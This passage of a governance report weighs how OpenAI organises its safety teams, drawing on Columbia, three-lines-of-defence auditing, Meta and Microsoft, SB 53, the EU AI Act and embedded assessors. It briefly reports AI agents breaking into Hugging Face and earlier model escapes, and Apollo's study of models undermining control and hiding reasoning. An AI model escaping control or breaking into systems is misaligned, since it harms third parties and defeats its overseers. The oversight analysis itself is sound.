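| Arrangement | Who hears the tester's objection | Who decides about Thursday |
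|---|---|---|
| Tester embedded in research | The head of research | The head of research |
| Standalone safety team that reports to research | The head of safety, then the head of research | The head of research |
| Standalone safety team that reports to the chief executive | The head of safety, then the chief executive | The chief executive |
| Tester embedded in research, with a separate safety authority that must approve launches | The head of research and the safety authority | Both, since either can delay the launch |

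The same person settles the dispute in the first two arrangements, although only one of them has a separate safety team. The head of safety may argue the case better than a single tester could. In the third arrangement, the dispute reaches the chief executive, who can overrule research. But the chief executive may want the launch just as badly, and has only the safety team's word against the research team's.

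Under the fourth arrangement, if nobody can settle the question by Thursday, the launch waits until the authority is satisfied. Under the other three, it will probably go ahead unless the tester persuades someone to delay it. The tester in the fourth arrangement is also embedded, and might have noticed the behaviour during training, when it was easier to fix and there was no launch date. But an overcautious authority can hold back a useful product because of a faulty test.

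For everyday disagreements, OpenAI since July 2026 looks most like the second arrangement. The Safety Advisory Group, Altman and the board's Safety and Security Committee can all be involved in a serious case, but the advisory group can only recommend. It matters who interprets the rules, as the argument over GPT-5.3-Codex shows. OpenAI decided in February that a safeguard in its own framework did not apply because the model lacked long-range autonomy. After the Hugging Face incident, Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project told Nolan that the model responsible "clearly has long-range autonomy" and asked where the safeguards were. An independent authority might have agreed with OpenAI in February, but the company would not have been ruling on its own compliance.

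### What investigators found at NASA

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) concluded that NASA's culture "had as much to do with this accident as the foam".

NASA had promised to launch a section of the International Space Station on 19 February 2004. By the autumn of 2002, meeting that date meant preparing ten flights in under 16 months. Headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the date. Senior managers denied that the schedule put undue pressure on anyone, but the board believed the staff who described a good deal of it.

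In October 2002, foam from the same part of the tank hit a booster rocket on another flight. Managers had treated every earlier known loss of foam from there as an anomaly. This time they only asked for a study of the cause, to be finished after the next launch, and then postponed the deadline until after Columbia's launch. Columbia took off in January with the problem unsolved. When engineers asked for pictures of the damaged wing during the flight, managers refused, so the engineers had to prove there was a danger without the evidence they needed.

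NASA already had separate safety organisations, so the Columbia disaster is a poor argument for simply creating one. The shuttle programme paid for much of the safety staff's work, and could "buy" more or less of it depending on its budget. One official at the Johnson Space Center held safety jobs for the centre, the programme and headquarters at once, and was supposed to independently assess work that included their own. Safety staff were largely silent in the key meetings during the flight. After the Challenger disaster in 1986, a presidential commission recommended a safety office with direct authority across the agency. NASA created the office but did not give it that authority.

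Some of the findings support embedding. The investigators criticized NASA for separating system safety engineering, the study of how a whole system can fail, from mainstream engineering, which left it too weak to influence the shuttle's design. They admired the US Navy's nuclear reactor programme, where the same engineers are responsible for both technical requirements and safety. The Navy had gone more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident.

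The board recommended that NASA combine technical knowledge with independence. It wanted an authority that would:

- write the technical standards and be the only body able to grant exceptions
- decide what counted as an anomaly
- check independently that a shuttle was ready to launch
- get its money directly from headquarters and have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

As board member Stephen Turcotte put it, according to Warwick, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins."

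The board also gave figures on independent checks. The Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit research centre that works for the US government, verifies that Air Force rockets are ready for launch and is under no pressure over schedule or cost. Those rockets failed in 2.9% of launches, compared with 14.6% for commercial rockets. The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of independent checks, because the two groups may also have differed in their rockets, payloads and budgets.

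Columbia also shows how safety work can suffer when it moves to a new team. Boeing had recently moved the work of estimating debris damage from California to Houston. NASA had predicted that the move would increase risk through 2003, because few experienced engineers were willing to relocate. Columbia's last flight was the first for which the Houston group did the analysis without supervision from California. The group used a computer model on a piece of debris 400 times larger than those the model was designed for, and nobody asked the California team for help. So when OpenAI says that a dissolved team's work continues elsewhere, it also matters whether the people who know how to do the work went with it.

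### How much of this applies to OpenAI?

The closest parallel is that both organisations got used to warning signs. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring, drew on the company's own disclosures to describe the weeks before the Hugging Face break-in. On 27 June, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity by AI agents to a cybersecurity test, but advised that stopping the test "was not required". OpenAI resumed cybersecurity testing three days after the 4 July outage. One employee said that "related incidents have been happening for a while".

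OpenAI's situation also differs greatly from NASA's and the Navy's. NASA had a clear rule that the shuttle's tank should not shed foam, so anyone could see when a flight had broken it. OpenAI's thresholds are much more open to interpretation, and an independent authority would have to settle what they mean before it could enforce them. The head of the Navy's reactor programme serves for at least eight years, long enough to learn from old mistakes, while Preparedness had three heads in under three years. OpenAI also releases models far more often than NASA launched shuttles, so a slow review would be more disruptive.

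The report also covers only one failure, so it cannot show how many organisations with similar faults never had a disaster. Its evidence is better for particular problems, such as safety staff depending on the programme they check, than for any one way of arranging teams.

### Three lines of defence

Banks often divide responsibility for risk among three "lines of defence". Schuett proposed a version for AI companies:

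- In the first line, the people who build the product manage its risks.
- In the second, specialists help them and challenge their decisions.
- In the third, internal auditors check both groups and report to the board.

This plan needs both embedded and separate staff. Schuett would make research leads responsible for the risks of their own projects, but he is less committed to creating a new team for the second line. He thinks a special AI risk team could make it less clear who is responsible at a large technology company, and that a smaller lab could give the work to people on existing teams. He also suggests that companies should arguably not give second-line duties to their technical safety, ethics and policy teams, which rarely see risk management as their job.

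Schuett is much firmer about the auditors. Board members work part-time and depend on executives for most of what they know about the company. If executives leave something out, the board may never ask about it. Internal auditors who do not answer to those executives can tell the board what is missing. Outside auditors can help, but Schuett thinks they lack context, may not get sensitive information and usually see the company at only one point in time.

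There is little evidence that the three lines model works. Schuett found no high-quality studies of whether it reduces risk, even though 88% of 415 chief auditors surveyed in Austria, Germany and Switzerland said their organisations used it. The closest evidence concerns internal audit alone and comes from a small survey of what managers thought, covering 37 chief auditors at multinational companies in Germany. It compared parts of the same company and found that managers whose units had been audited perceived a greater fall in risk than the others did. Critics of the model also warn that putting several people in charge leaves nobody really in charge.

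At OpenAI, the research groups correspond to the first line, and Safety Systems and the Safety Advisory Group roughly to the second. OpenAI does not appear to have announced a third line, an internal audit team that checks its model safety work and reports to the board. By Schuett's standard, this gap is more serious than the loss of Mission Alignment, which is not known to have audited anything.

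### The breakups at Microsoft and Meta

Microsoft and Meta both broke up responsible-AI teams in 2023. In March, Platformer reported that Microsoft had laid off its ethics and society team, which had shrunk from about 30 people to seven. The team had helped product designers apply the company's principles for responsible AI. Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which sets the rules centrally, but closed the group that worked most closely with its products.

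Meta's breakup of its Responsible AI team is more like OpenAI's. The Information reported in November 2023 that Meta had split up the team and moved most of its members to the company's generative AI group. Meta said this would bring them closer to product development.

Later events at Microsoft and Meta don't clearly show whether losing these teams mattered. Microsoft reported in 2024 that more than 400 people at the company worked on responsible AI, so the layoffs had not ended the work. Meta had a serious failure in 2025, when it emerged that its internal guidelines had allowed chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Meta removed the passages. The old team might have objected to them, but nobody has shown that it would have seen them or been able to stop them. A year later, Meta rose from sixth to fourth in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026),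 which grades AI companies on their safety practices.

Neither company published figures that would allow a comparison of its safety work before and after it lost its team. The cases show that safety work can survive the loss of a team, but they offer little evidence on whether the work gets better or worse. Meta's experience does give OpenAI a reason to doubt that moving people closer to product development will by itself prevent bad decisions.

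### Who outside the safety teams can stop OpenAI?

OpenAI would still have duties to its nonprofit's board, two US states and the European Union if it dissolved all of its safety teams. None of those duties requires it to keep a particular safety team.

| Check | What it can require or stop | Must OpenAI keep a particular staff team? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and Security Committee | Can require safeguards and halt a release | No |
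| Commitments to Delaware and California | Protect the committee's powers and the nonprofit's control, but do not give the states approval of each release | No |
| California's SB 53 | Makes OpenAI publish safety rules and follow them, with fines for violations. Cannot block a release in advance | No |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Require OpenAI to assess and reduce serious risks. The European Commission can impose fines and restrict or withdraw a model in the EU | No, but someone must be responsible for the work |
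| Embedded assessors | Can investigate within agreed limits and publish findings. Cannot stop a release | No |

### The Safety and Security Committee

The committee's powers are now part of the commitments OpenAI made so that the attorneys general of Delaware and California would not object to its October 2025 restructuring. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the committee can halt a release "even where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit" it, such as when staff rate a model below High.

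In the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI also agreed to give the committee an "effective approval right" over the business's actions on safety and security. OpenAI must tell the attorney general before materially changing the committee's authority. It doesn't have to give similar notice before breaking up a staff team such as Preparedness, though the subject could come up at the quarterly meetings the agreement allows.

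Critics doubted that the nonprofit would ever use its power. When the agreements came out, one of them, Weissman, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, has since provided some evidence. He testified in Musk's lawsuit that the committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model, and that its requests for more information had caused delays in many other cases. He said the company had not pushed back. Not For Private Gain, which reported the testimony, called it encouraging but noted that the public does not know which models the committee delayed or why.

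This makes the committee the strongest known check on OpenAI's releases, and the safety teams have had no comparable power. But the committee can act only on what it knows. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit has any dedicated staff to oversee the business. It is also unclear whether anyone told the committee about the earlier escapes before the Hugging Face break-in. Without auditors or staff of their own, the committee's part-time members presumably learn about risks mostly from OpenAI's managers and safety teams. A safety team that can speak openly to the committee is therefore valuable even if it cannot stop anything itself.

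The overlap between the two boards is another weakness. OpenAI agreed that, within a year of the restructuring, a second director besides Kolter would sit only on the nonprofit's board. It had not named that director when Not For Private Gain published its update in September 2026, about a month before the deadline.

### California's law and the EU's rules

SB 53, a California law in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and to report critical safety incidents to the state. They must also give employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of such incidents an anonymous way to raise concerns. The law protects these employees from retaliation if they report a catastrophic danger. This helps them deliver bad news, but it doesn't cover colleagues without such duties. A safety researcher who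 moved to a product team would keep the protection as long as the new job still included that work.

But OpenAI writes the framework it has to follow. In May 2026, it published a document on its legal duties, the Frontier Governance Framework, which is separate from its Preparedness Framework. The coalition Not For Private Gain calls the new document a "watered-down version". According to the coalition, it leaves out the promise to stop developing a Critical model and applies mostly to models that OpenAI releases outside the company. It also doesn't make the Safety Advisory Group responsible for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. If that reading is right, OpenAI could break some of its best-known promises without violating the framework that SB 53 makes binding.

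The fines are also small. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, which OpenAI takes in about every 13 minutes at the annualized revenue of about $40 billion that CTech reported in August. Bad publicity or a court case would probably worry the company more.

The EU's AI Act has stronger penalties. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. Since August 2025, the act has required these developers to have a risk policy like the Preparedness Framework, which Nolan calls voluntary in itself. The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules a year later. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is higher. A company with a turnover of $40 billion could be fined up to $1.2 billion.

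The EU also comes closest to regulating how a company organizes its safety work. Companies can show that they comply with the act by following the EU's code of practice, which requires them to decide who oversees serious risks, who manages them, who supports and monitors that work, and who checks it independently. These roles closely resemble Schuett's three lines. Companies must also give the responsible people enough staff, information and computing power. OpenAI could meet these requirements with one large safety team or with people spread across several departments. But it would have a problem under the code if it spread them so thinly that nobody was clearly responsible.

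### The embedded assessors

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that staff from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would examine parts of its safety work from inside the company. In principle, this has the advantages of both arrangements, because the assessors can see a model before it is finished, but OpenAI's research managers do not employ them or write their performance reviews.

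Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work at OpenAI for four months. The team will study whether training encourages models to undermine human control, whether models do so in tests or when OpenAI's own staff use them, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce staff will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests, including how well they catch deception and manipulation.

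In September, Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", but the pilot gives them much less. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

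Independent assessors should be good at hearing bad news that employees do not want to give their managers, and this restriction makes that harder. An employee who wants to report a problem quietly may not do so if OpenAI has to know about the conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the pilot and thought OpenAI had chosen credible partners, but concluded that it did not meet Altman's commitment.

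The assessors have more freedom to publish than earlier evaluators had. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve METR's report. Under the new agreements, the assessors publish their own conclusions, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo also negotiated the right to explain publicly what limits it worked under, so readers should find out if OpenAI kept important evidence from it.

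OpenAI was already doing fairly well on outside testing before the pilot. Several months earlier, the Future of Life Institute had ranked it first for risk assessment, partly because it worked with a variety of external testers, although Anthropic had the highest overall grade. But the assessors' access is temporary, and OpenAI sets its limits. Apollo's four months will end in spring 2027 if the work began when OpenAI announced it. OpenAI has not committed to renewing the agreement.
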